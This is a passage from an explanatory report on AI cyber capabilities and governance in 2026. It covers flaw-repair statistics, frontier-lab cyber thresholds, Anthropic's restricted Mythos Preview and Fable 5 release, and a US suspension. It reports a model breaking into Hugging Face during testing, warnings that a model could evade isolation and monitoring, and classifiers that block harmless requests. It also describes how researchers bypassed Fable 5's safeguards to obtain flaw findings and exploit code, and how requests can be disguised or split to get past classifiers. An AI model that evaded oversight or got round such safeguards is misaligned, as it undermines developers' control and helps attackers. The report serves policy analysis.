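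The disagreement depends partly on how long attackers will take to catch up. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as strong as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, and thought some might release them without adequate safeguards. OpenAI's Astra, published in September, came sooner than that and far exceeded Mythos Preview's results on ExploitBench, although OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to vetted users.

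It also depends on how many flaws defenders fix in the meantime.

### How quickly defenders fix what they find

By 22 May 2026, about six and a half weeks after the start of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for trusted defenders, Anthropic and roughly 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The clearest figures on repair come from Anthropic's separate scan of open-source software:

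| Stage, for flaws of high or critical severity | Number |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked by reviewers | 1,752 |
| Confirmed by reviewers as high or critical | 1,094 |
| Reported to maintainers, including some that nobody had checked | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

Maintainers had fixed 14% of the severe flaws reported to them. Across all severities, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts 97 confirmed fixes among 1,596 reports to 281 projects, or about 6%.

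In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) complained that almost none of the flaws had been patched and that Anthropic was asking people to trust figures without publishing the details behind them. He also rejected the idea that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. Its lead on ExploitBench doesn't settle that point, because the test measures exploitation, not discovery. Anthropic has a reason to withhold the details, since a full list of unpatched flaws would help attackers, but outsiders can't check the most important claims until the fixes are out.

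Anthropic gives three explanations for the small number of fixes. Its policy gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, so many still had time left. Some projects fix flaws without announcing it, and Anthropic may have missed those fixes. And many maintainers are overloaded. The first two explanations mean 14% was an early and probably incomplete count, but the third has independent evidence. Willison quotes Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, saying he spends hours every day on security reports, many of them very good. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

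Severe flaws took an average of two weeks to fix. If that average covers only finished fixes, the true figure will be higher, because the slowest repairs were not yet included.

Besides the 455 reported flaws without a fix, Anthropic had another 827 waiting to be reported, for a total of 1,282. Even if all 75 fixes came after the programme began, maintainers were completing only about 12 a week. At that pace, a six-month head start would remove about 310 of the flaws, or 24%. Doubling either the head start or the speed of repair would double that share. The pace has probably risen since May, as more of the 90-day periods have ended, but limited access alone does little for software that nobody has time to repair.

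Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. This is only a rough comparison of the two models, because the searches took place at different times and on different versions of the browser. Mozilla controls its own code and has staff to repair it, so the repairs did not have to wait for a volunteer. An organisation like this can use early access to a restricted model to remove many flaws before attackers get a similar one.

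Good evidence also supports wide access. In three weeks, business customers of Anthropic's Claude Security product used Claude Opus 4.7, a publicly available model, to fix more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to these companies fixing their own code. The total can't be compared directly with the 97 open-source fixes, because many more organisations may have taken part and the flaws may have been easier. Still, customers who could act on a weaker model's findings made far more confirmed repairs than the overloaded volunteers who received a stronger model's findings.

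This favours wide access for people who repair their own software. It is a weaker argument for giving everyone a tool for finding flaws in other people's software, because more reports would make the queue longer without adding anyone to work through it. The case for wide access is stronger if attackers have a comparable model, because criminals will then find many of these flaws anyway, and a maintainer with a long queue is better off than one who doesn't know about the flaws. Until attackers have such a model, an unnoticed flaw in old code is fairly safe, and a hasty public report could make it more dangerous.

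In June, Anthropic announced that it would gradually shift its support from finding flaws to reporting them, fixing them and getting the fixes installed. Many of its partners were already using Mythos Preview to write patches.

### When fixes come too fast

Large companies have since become much faster at fixing security flaws. Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 of them in October 2026, up from about 170 a year earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes*). Customers then have to install these fixes, any of which can break something.

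On 17 November, an internal US National Security Agency (NSA) network that carries classified messages went down. In October, researchers had used AI to help find widespread flaws in PHP, a programming language behind many of the world's websites, and authorities had urged everyone to update. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems did "not come back up" after the patching, and that this had happened at the NSA. CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability* cites several other sources for the same explanation. *Outage of NSA's classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the network seemed to be working again by 20 November.

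The evidence is weaker for the other outages that month. Three unnamed people told The Washington Sun that bank executives and the NSA had privately blamed rushed fixes to flaws that AI had found. But Microsoft traced its outage to a hidden defect in a network fix it had begun installing in the summer, and said AI was not the cause. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug. The government found no sign that the outages were connected.

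Installing more fixes could cause more failures even if each fix were as reliable as before. Suppose a fix has a one-in-a-thousand chance of disabling an important system. An organisation that installs 170 fixes a month has about a 16% chance of at least one such failure, and one that installs 1,400 has about a 75% chance. Most organisations would install fewer because they don't use every Microsoft product, but their risk grows in the same way. Rushing adds to the risk because people test less. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*, reports that former security officials warn that pressure to fix flaws quickly can cause more downtime.

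Waiting to install a fix is also risky now that attackers use AI to study published fixes. A hospital that tests every update for three weeks is less likely to break its own systems, but it gives criminals three weeks to turn the fix into an exploit. Wide access to AI makes it harder to choose between installing fixes immediately and testing them first if it mainly produces more fixes, but easier if it also helps organisations test them.

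Some of Anthropic's partners avoid the choice for new software by having Mythos Preview check it before release. A flaw they remove at that stage needs no emergency update and leaves no published fix for attackers to study.

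## The thresholds AI companies have written

Fixing software and attacking it draw on the same skills, so any model that is good at fixing software will also have some ability to attack it. Many developers therefore write down in advance how much of this ability calls for stronger protection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares how Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI do this. All six belong to the forum, an industry body, so this is an insiders' account, but it describes plainly how much the companies have left undefined.

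### Four ways to set a limit

The forum distinguishes four kinds of threshold. A government deciding which cars need a special licence would have similar options:

| Kind of threshold | For a car | For an AI model | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Engine size | Computing power used in training | More computing power does not always mean more danger |
| Capability | Top speed | What the model can do, such as write exploits | Hard to test, and linked to harm only indirectly |
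| Outcome | Whether it could smash through a shop front | Whether it could bring about a particular disaster | Realistic scenarios are hard to define and test |
| Risk | Expected deaths per year | Likelihood and severity of harm | Hard to estimate reliably |

Most AI companies use capability thresholds for cyber attacks. These thresholds are a compromise, because a model's capabilities are a better guide to danger than computing power and are easier to measure than harm.

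The thresholds mostly address models that let people with little training carry out sophisticated attacks and models that carry out complete attacks by themselves. Nearly every company also treats a model's discovery of zero-days as a major warning sign. The frameworks generally contain little about expert attackers, such as intelligence agencies, who may gain less from a model but could do the most harm with it. Companies also haven't settled how to compare a little help for thousands of novices with a lot of help for one group.

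The forum recommends judging a model on several kinds of evidence, because a single test will rarely be conclusive. It lists five abilities as strong signs of danger if the model is significantly better at them than existing tools: planning attacks, finding zero-days, writing complex malware, gaining higher privileges inside a system, and attacking a hardened target on its own. Nobody yet knows which combination of evidence is enough.

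Companies also use different tests. The forum's incomplete list of public cyber benchmarks has nine entries. Only two of them, Cybench and SWE-bench Verified, are cited by more than one company, and SWE-bench Verified tests ordinary programming. Two companies that both report a model as "below the threshold" may therefore have measured quite different things.

### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

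OpenAI defined its two cyber levels in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches High if it removes the bottlenecks that stop attackers from working on a larger scale, either by automating whole attacks on "reasonably hardened targets" or by automatically finding flaws that matter in real attacks and turning them into exploits.

A model can also reach Critical in either of two ways. The first is to use suitable tools, "without human intervention", to find unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits "of all severity levels" for them. The second is to devise and carry out a new strategy for attacking hardened targets when given only a broad goal.

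OpenAI's High threshold mainly concerns an increase in the kinds of attacks that already happen. For example, a gang that robbed ten dental practices a month might rob a hundred. Critical covers dangers with no real precedent, such as one person being able to break into military or industrial systems at will. OpenAI's minimum for "severe harm" is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

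Both levels follow the procedure described earlier, from preset test scores to a decision by the chief executive or a delegate, but the consequences differ:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm | The same requirement, for a more dangerous model |
| During development | Security controls; safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm, even if OpenAI never plans to release the model |
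| If OpenAI has not worked out the safeguards | No release | No further development |

Release is a natural point to intervene at High, because criminals can't use a model that only OpenAI's staff can access. At Critical, the model might cause severe harm even if OpenAI hasn't released it, because it escapes or someone steals it.

Models became dangerous during development before they reached the Critical threshold. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, was rated only High. In its 2025 text, OpenAI had already warned that a High model able to act alone for long periods might get around the company's isolation and monitoring, leaving OpenAI unable to track the model's other risks. But OpenAI required safeguards against misbehaviour only for "large-scale" internal use, which arguably does not include a test run.

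OpenAI's rule about halting development requires it to stop only until it has "specified" safeguards that would meet a Critical standard, which is easier than having them in place. A separate rule makes up for much of this weakness by requiring adequate safeguards throughout development. However, the 2025 text gives detailed examples of safeguards only for the High standard, so outsiders could not tell from it what a Critical standard would involve.

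### One test result, two verdicts

Suppose testers give a model a week with each of ten fully updated products: three browsers, three operating systems, two databases and two controllers for factory equipment. The model finds and exploits unknown flaws in two browsers, one operating system and one database. Two of the exploits take full control of the computer, and the other two only read some private data. The testers chose the targets and restarted the model once after a power cut, but gave no other help.

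Two careful readers could disagree about whether this model meets the first definition of Critical:

| Wording | Why the model qualifies | Why it does not |
|---|---|---|
| "many" | The four products run on hundreds of millions of computers | Four is a minority of the ten, and a tiny share of all important systems |
| "hardened" | Every product had its latest updates and normal defences | Nobody was watching for intruders, as a well-run company would |
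| "critical systems" | Hospitals and power companies depend on browsers and operating systems | The model failed on both factory controllers, the only industrial equipment in the test |
| "all severity levels" | The exploits ranged from a data leak to full control | The model reached full control on only two products |
| "without human intervention" | Nobody helped with the attacks | People picked the targets and restarted the model |

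Some of these readings are more reasonable than others. A power cut is weak evidence about a model's skill, and if choosing a target counted as intervention, hardly any test could show that a model was Critical. Taken literally, "all severity levels" would exclude a model that could write only devastating exploits, because it could not write minor ones. OpenAI presumably means the full range up to the most severe, but the phrase could still mean that the model must cover this range either across all the targets combined or for each one.

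The dispute over what "hardened" means is more difficult to resolve. The Frontier Model Forum found limited agreement on what counts as good security practice. Experts spent months securing Zero Energy, the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network, but nobody defended it during the attacks. Readers would disagree about whether that network was hardened.

It is unclear whether the model reached Critical by the second route, which requires it to work from only a broad goal, because the testers also gave it specific products to attack. This route also requires a "novel" strategy, and people could disagree about whether a new combination of known techniques qualifies.

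OpenAI has also described Critical in looser terms. When it gave GPT-6 Astra this rating in September 2026, it said the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". This summary leaves out "all severity levels", does not require the systems to be critical, and seems to allow some human help. A public summary need not include every term of a definition, but the model in the example would meet the summary more easily than the full definition, so its rating could depend on which one OpenAI's decision-makers use.

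The standard of proof can matter more than the wording of a threshold. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written mainly to meet legal requirements, has a top cyber tier with almost the same definition as Critical. OpenAI says there that it has sometimes treated a model as past a threshold because it could not rule out that the model was. Under that approach, both readers might agree to protect the model in the example as if it were Critical, since six failed week-long attempts do not show that it could never succeed.

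According to the same document, some tests can only rule a level out. A model that fails simple security puzzles probably can't break into an updated browser, but one that solves them all may not be able to either.

### Google's early warnings

In January 2026, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold covered any model that helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". It does not specify the type of attack, the target or the attacker's skill. That makes it flexible, since any kind of help can count, but it would be even harder for an outsider to apply than OpenAI's definition.

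Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls such a threshold a "critical capability level". Google DeepMind (2025) narrowed these levels to the threats it thought needed the strictest governance. The framework's April 2026 update added "tracked" levels for significant but less severe risks in some areas, but not in cyber. Google may add more tracked levels later.

A model should reach an *alert threshold* before it reaches a critical level. Google bases these early warnings on test results, expert opinion and other information, and sets the thresholds low enough to leave a safety margin until the next full assessment.

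The margin has to grow when progress speeds up. Suppose a critical level corresponds to tasks that take an expert 20 hours, and the company makes a full assessment every six months. The table uses the UK AI Security Institute's two estimates of how fast models' time horizons were doubling:

| Time horizon doubles every | Growth in six months | Alert needed at |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (estimate from November 2025) | × 1.7 | About 12 hours |
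| 4.7 months (estimate from February 2026) | × 2.4 | About 8 hours |

If progress sped up and a company kept the 12-hour alert, a model just below the alert at one assessment could be well past the critical level by the next. Google can lower its alert thresholds or test more often to prevent this. It can also raise an alert threshold if a model reaches it but Google judges the model to be still far from the critical level. Raising the threshold is a sensible response to a false alarm, but a company in a hurry could also do it to put off an inconvenient decision.

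Safety margins are hard to get right. In a 2024 review published with its policy's version history, Anthropic (2026) admitted that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish the margin it had promised. Its methods could not produce confident predictions, so it had relied partly on rough ones.

When a model triggers an alert, Google assesses how close it is to the critical level, with help from internal and external experts, and draws up a response plan. If the model has reached that level, Google must decide before releasing it widely whether the risk remaining after safeguards is acceptable. Google uses a *safety case*, a structured argument with supporting evidence, to help make this decision. Its internal governance bodies may allow a low-risk release, such as one to a few trusted testers, before the usual assessment.

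For cyber misuse, Google requires these safeguards only when people outside the company will use the model, whereas OpenAI's Critical level applies even to a model that never leaves the company. Google has separate levels for models that might act against their developer's wishes, and its rules on protecting a model's files also apply during development. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, the April update raised the security standard for misuse risks, adding measures against insiders and well-funded non-state attackers.

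### Anthropic has no formal cyber threshold

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy appears to have no formal threshold for cyber attacks. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 and updated it three more times by the end of May. Its published account of these changes discusses thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and for AI that speeds up AI research, but none for cyber attacks. Anthropic's June 2026 system card also reported cyber results separately from the evaluations the company runs under the policy.

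The Frontier Model Forum lists a cyber threshold for Anthropic, which is the ability to significantly enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks. But that entry describes Anthropic's position in January, before the rewrite.

Because Anthropic's policy has no cyber threshold, no cyber test result automatically triggers a particular restriction. Anthropic can still impose one, as it did in April when it kept Claude Mythos Preview from general release. That month, it also amended the policy to make clear that it can pause development or take other measures the policy does not require.

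This approach lets Anthropic respond to an unexpected danger without first arguing about whether it fits a definition, but it gives outsiders less to hold the company to. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview to everyone, critics who called the decision reckless could not have pointed to a cyber threshold that the company had ignored.

Under the rewritten policy, Anthropic publishes Risk Reports, which give outsiders another way to examine its decisions. The reports are meant to quantify the combined risk from all its released models. Since late April, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose Anthropic's board, has been able to request outside reviews of these reports, and the reviewers have needed its approval. A good report could be more informative than a threshold because it would have to estimate the danger instead of only showing whether a model had crossed a line.

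### Where Amazon, Meta and Microsoft differ

These three companies use some of the same ideas, but their thresholds depend on different things. The forum recorded them in January 2026:

| Company | Level | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Single threshold | Gives a moderately skilled person substantial help, beyond what public tools offer, to find valuable new vulnerabilities and automate their exploitation |
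| Meta | Cyber 1 | Takes over a well-protected company network automatically |
| Meta | Cyber 2 | Finds critical zero-days in popular, well-secured software and exploits them reliably before defenders can fix them |
| Meta | Cyber 3 | Causes widespread economic damage through large-scale fraud and scams |
| Microsoft | High | Gives someone of low to medium skill meaningful help with highly disruptive or destructive attacks |
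| Microsoft | Critical | Helps a low-skilled person find and exploit major vulnerabilities, or lets well-funded experts use new strategies against hardened targets |

Amazon's threshold rises as other tools improve. Suppose a new model helps a computer science student find and exploit flaws in phone apps. If no public tool can do this, the model may cross the threshold. If a free open-weight model can already do it equally well, the new model stays below the threshold because it adds nothing, even though the student is just as dangerous with it. OpenAI uses a more fixed comparison when it chooses which dangers to track. It asks whether people could do the same harm without advanced AI, for example with the tools available in 2021.

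Meta defines its levels by outcomes. For Cyber 1, it gives examples of good protection, such as a fully updated network where users need more than a password to log in, which is more specific than "hardened". Whether a model meets Cyber 2 also depends on defenders. The same model could meet it if software companies took a month to find and fix their flaws, but not if they took a day. Cyber 3 concerns scams, which don't require software flaws because a scammer can persuade people to hand over their money, so the exploit tests described earlier would do little to show whether a model meets it.

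Microsoft's Critical level is unusual because it explicitly covers help given to experts. A model could reach it by helping a well-funded intelligence agency devise new attacks, even if the model were useless to amateurs.

### Ability and remaining risk

An ability threshold concerns what a model can do without safeguards, while a threshold on *remaining risk*, also called residual risk, concerns the harm that is still likely once safeguards are in place.

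The earlier invented estimate of ransomware damage illustrates the difference. Expected harm was $20 million a year without the model, $72 million if every attacker had it and $25.2 million if only a tenth did. If the company accepted total expected harm of up to $30 million a year, it could release the model to vetted users but could not publish its files for anyone to download. An ability threshold would treat the model the same way however it was released.

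OpenAI and Google use both kinds of threshold. A model's ability determines whether it needs special protection, and the remaining risk determines whether that protection is good enough for release. The forum reports that companies often test a model before adding safeguards, again afterwards, and once more as close to release as possible. The first round measures ability, and the later ones help to estimate the remaining risk.

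Neither company's published rules give a figure for the acceptable remaining risk from cyber attacks. Google lists the factors it considers, including how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, past incidents and what other public models can do. It acknowledges that these assessments will often be partly subjective.

OpenAI puts numbers on the harms its governance framework covers, such as an incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. The company's Preparedness Framework sets the financial figure more than a hundred times higher, yet the two documents define their top cyber levels almost identically. OpenAI explains that the documents serve different purposes and may define catastrophic risk differently, but the same description of ability can hardly correspond closely to both amounts of harm.

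Taking rival models into account can also weaken protection over time. If a similar model is already available with few safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. That release can then become part of the comparison for the next one. If six successive releases each raised expected harm by 20%, each increase might look modest, but expected harm would roughly triple (1.2⁶ ≈ 3).

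OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It must rigorously confirm the release, judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. This last condition limits a race to the bottom, but if the rival's safeguards were very weak, OpenAI's could still end up much weaker than planned.

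### Complaints about vagueness and self-judgement

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an online commentary on the 2025 version, calls the High cyber threshold "pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high". It objects especially to the word "automating", because AI could make human attackers far more dangerous before it could replace them. A later trial by Yu and colleagues supports this concern, since AI helped many penetration testers get into an internal network that the AI did not reach alone.

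The commentary also says it is unclear how much assurance OpenAI's safeguards against misuse must provide. But it does not treat cyber misuse as an especially grave danger, at least while the developer can withdraw the model, because small-scale misuse would probably be noticed before anything worse happened. This argument is reasonable for phishing or ordinary ransomware but weaker for an exploit that spreads between machines by itself.

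The companies largely accept that their thresholds are vague. In its report on their behalf, the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that words such as "significant" and "meaningful" leave developers to use their own judgement and make their results harder to compare. It suggests working towards shared definitions.

Exact scores alone would not solve the problem, because models can saturate a test within months, as Astra did with ExploitBench. Clearer wording would probably last longer. For example, OpenAI could list the types of system that count as critical and state how many a model must break into to meet the threshold.

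Even with clearer wording, each company would still judge its own models, often when it has a commercial reason to release them. The people who run the tests are therefore especially important. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a dispute about whether OpenAI still has a dedicated team for this work. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains.

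OpenAI's rules include some checks on the company's judgement of itself. Employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the Safety Advisory Group's recommendations, and can report suspected violations. The board can overrule the chief executive. All of these people work for or govern OpenAI, so the checks are more likely to catch a careless decision than one the whole leadership supports. The forum acknowledges that decisions about acceptable risk need input from policymakers and independent experts.

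Formal thresholds still require judgement. In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached one of its thresholds for AI research. It admitted that ruling out that threshold was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

### Rules that change under pressure

Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework after the Hugging Face break-in and the early findings about Astra. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical. It was still planning the update on 18 August 2026, and two weeks later it gave Astra a Critical rating.

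OpenAI defended the rewrite by arguing that more capable models needed a broader approach, with closer monitoring and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, goes further, arguing that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any training run of this kind on their most advanced models. OpenAI was still working on a framework to codify these practices. The company was proposing stricter rules, at least for development, though after the incident that had shown the need for them.

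Other changes have loosened the rules. Anthropic once completed a round of tests three days after its policy's three-month deadline, and in 2024 it extended the interval to six months. It argued that the extra days had produced better tests and that a short deadline encouraged rushed testing. This is plausible, but a longer interval also gives models more time to improve unnoticed. At the pace the UK AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026, time horizons would grow by about 60% in three months and 140% in six.

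Companies will have to keep revising these rules, because nobody can foresee every new ability. Outsiders can judge a revision better if they can see what changed. For most new versions of its policy, Anthropic publishes a copy with the changes marked, so anyone can check which requirements it has removed or weakened.

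## Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview and its later split release

Anthropic had no written cyber threshold it could use to decide what to do with Claude Mythos Preview. On 7 April 2026, it announced that it did not plan to make the model generally available and published a technical post on the model's capabilities. The post uses mainly flaws in real software as evidence, because Mythos Preview already scored close to the maximum on most of Anthropic's usual cyber tests.

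### Thousands of unknown flaws

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had the model search current software for zero-days, flaws that nobody had yet discovered, because it might have recalled older flaws from its training data. People chose the programs and wrote a short opening instruction, and the model did nearly all the remaining work alone.

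Within a few weeks, Anthropic reported, the model had found thousands of zero-days, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The company described only a handful, because most had no fix yet. Those it did describe vary a lot in how much they would help an attacker:

| Software | What Mythos Preview produced | What an attacker could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBSD, a security-focused operating system | A flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years | Crash a machine from a distance, but not control it |
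| FFmpeg, which many programs use to handle video | A 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times | Probably little, since Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit |
| The Linux kernel | Several flaws combined into one attack | Turn an ordinary user account into full control of the machine |
| FreeBSD, another operating system | A working exploit against its file-sharing server | Take full control over the network, without an account |

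The OpenBSD and FFmpeg flaws show how well the model can find them. The Linux and FreeBSD attacks are better reasons for restricting it, because they give an attacker control of a machine. The model also failed at times, such as when it found a flaw in software that keeps cloud customers' systems apart but could not build a working exploit for it.

About a thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and turned up several dozen findings besides the 27-year-old flaw. The run that found that flaw cost under $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the total is a better estimate of what an attacker would pay, and a criminal gang could easily afford it.

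Carlini and colleagues also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model to find a way into a program overnight and had a complete, working exploit the next morning. This anecdote is the most direct evidence that the model could help people who lack expertise. However, the post does not give the number of engineers who tried and failed, and people who work at an AI company probably know better than most how to get results from a model.

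### From the findings to the restriction

Anthropic expected any advantage that models like Mythos Preview give attackers to be temporary. Carlini and colleagues compare these models to fuzzers, automated crash-finding tools like those behind OSS-Fuzz. When fuzzers first appeared, people worried that attackers would use them to find flaws faster. Attackers did, but fuzzers have since become an essential part of defence. In the long run, Anthropic expects AI models to become essential to defence too, as developers use them to remove flaws before software ships.

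According to this argument, the danger comes in the months or years before then, when attackers might use old flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Anthropic expected other developers to build similar models before long, so it could not keep these abilities from attackers indefinitely, but it could let defenders start first.

The comparison with fuzzers is weakest for exploit building, the ability that worried Anthropic most. A fuzzer finds crashes but needs a human expert to write the exploit, while Mythos Preview can do both. Cheng and colleagues wrote in May that exploit building was one of the main reasons for the limited release. They were especially concerned that the model could turn separate flaws into useful parts of an attack and then combine the parts.

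Anthropic made this judgement before anyone could measure the ability well, because no public exploit test was hard enough for Mythos Preview. ExploitBench and ExploitGym appeared about a month later, and the model's lead on both supported the decision. A developer that waited for a suitable benchmark would have had to delay the model anyway or release it without knowing how dangerous it was.

Anthropic said that before any general release it needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous answers. It planned to test them on an upcoming Opus model, where a mistake would do less harm.

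According to Carlini and colleagues, Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically to write exploits. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. If so, any developer that builds a much better programming model may face the same decision, even if it did not set out to build a hacking tool.

### Project Glasswing as an access programme

Project Glasswing gave access to the model to organisations whose software many people depend on. The eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon's cloud business, the bank JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and the security firms CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. They could use the model to look for flaws in their own code and in open-source code, and to test their defences by attacking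 them.

Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use. After that, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. It also donated $4 million to open-source security organisations, whose maintainers would have to deal with many of the findings.

On 2 June, Anthropic announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, many of them in fields such as power, water and healthcare that the first group had barely covered. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting access. Anthropic estimated that, for most of the new partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

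Choosing partners by how many people rely on their software makes efficient use of a small number of places. A single hospital would rarely qualify, but a company whose patient-record system runs in thousands of hospitals might. A hospital that installs the company's fixes then benefits without using the model itself. It gets no help with flaws in its own software, such as an in-house booking system.

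### One model under two names

In the same 2 June announcement, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed the safeguards needed for a general release. On 9 June, it launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone and described the safeguards as "now robust enough for a general release".

The two statements can be reconciled. In the first, Anthropic wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise. The safeguards it launched a week later were strong but imprecise, and Anthropic admitted that they would sometimes block harmless requests. It accepted these mistaken blocks so that people could use the model for everything else.

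Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have the same *weights*, the numbers a model learns in training that determine what it can do. They differ in the systems around them. Classifiers check whether each request to Fable 5 concerns cyber attacks, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. If it does, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user is told. Glasswing partners received Mythos 5 with the cyber blocks lifted.

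The bakery that could not use Mythos Preview for bookkeeping could therefore use Fable 5. If it asked Fable 5 to try to break into its own web shop, it would get an answer from Opus 4.8 or possibly a refusal. In early data, more than 95% of Fable sessions involved no switch to Opus 4.8. That average is a poor guide to a security team's experience, because the team's work consists largely of requests that set off the classifiers.

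Anthropic also began keeping data for 30 days from business customers' use of either model, so that it could spot attacks spread over many requests. Some customers previously had agreements under which Anthropic kept nothing, so this safeguard reduced privacy even for people who never asked the models about security.

### Does Fable 5 help attackers more than Opus 4.8?

Anthropic's case for releasing Fable 5 depends on every dangerous request going to Opus 4.8, which was already public. If that happens, an attacker who uses Fable 5 gets no more help with cyber attacks than Opus 4.8 offered, however capable Fable 5's own weights are.

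The test results fit this claim. Anthropic ran its cyber tests on Fable 5 in a mode that blocked flagged requests instead of passing them on, and the model made no progress. On ExploitBench, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs. Mythos 5, which has the same weights but no such blocks, reached code execution on more than half of the flaws in that test.

Nobody in these tests tried to get around the safeguards. ExploitBench tasks are open requests for an exploit, which a classifier can easily recognise. An attacker could disguise the purpose of a request or divide the work into parts. The 407 flags are therefore good evidence about direct requests but weak evidence about evasive ones. Anthropic tested deliberate evasion separately.

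It also matters why the other three runs went unflagged. If the classifiers miss attack requests at random, about one run in 137 goes unflagged, and monitoring should quickly catch an attacker who is flagged well over a hundred times for each miss. But if the three runs shared a feature that an attacker could copy, the next hundred attempts might all go unflagged.

The comparison also assumes that requests the classifiers allow are of little use in an attack. Much of the work in a crime is ordinary office work or programming, such as sorting thousands of stolen files to find the valuable ones. Fable 5 may do this better than Opus 4.8 without triggering any classifier. A gang that already has plenty of stolen files could gain from better sorting, though it would hardly matter to one that can't break in.

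Even if the claim is correct, it shows only that Fable 5 is no more dangerous than Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 still poses some risk, since it built working exploits for two of the 18 flaws in Xiao and colleagues' test on published Firefox fixes. The claim therefore supports releasing Fable 5 only if it was reasonable to release Opus 4.8.

### The US government stops both models

Three days after the launch, at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order from the US government. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes it as an export control directive, which legally limits what foreigners may obtain from the United States. The order barred all foreign nationals, including US residents and Anthropic employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5.

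Anthropic had no reliable way to check a customer's nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone, including American users, whom the order did not mention. Its other models stayed available, and Glasswing partners could presumably return to Mythos Preview.

According to Anthropic, the letter cited national security without giving details. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gave a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon, a Glasswing partner, had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. The government learned of the researchers' report and issued the order.

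Anthropic objected that the results were unremarkable. It tested weaker models on the same flaws, and Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could all identify them. Every model it tried could write the demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much smaller model. In Anthropic's view, the Amazon researchers had got the model to do routine defensive work that the safeguards blocked only as a precaution.

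This is the right comparison for judging what the bypass added in those cases, but it is less conclusive about what the bypass could have added elsewhere. Anthropic concluded that the technique gave no access to the abilities that set Mythos apart. The government evidently wanted to examine that conclusion before it let the models return.

Anthropic also objected to the standard the government had applied. No developer can yet make a model's safeguards impossible to bypass, and Anthropic had said so at the launch. It argued that if one narrow bypass were enough to withdraw a model, companies could hardly release new models at all. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted this done through a legal process with clear and transparent rules.

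The order also covered Mythos 5, although the reported problem was with Fable's safeguards and Anthropic had vetted the Mythos users. The restriction was meant to stop attackers from using a strong tool, but for two weeks the people defending important software couldn't use it either.

The government approved Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Free Press Journal reports that the Commerce Department lifted the controls. In a post quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". But the account of why the government acted comes almost entirely from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the problem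 look small.

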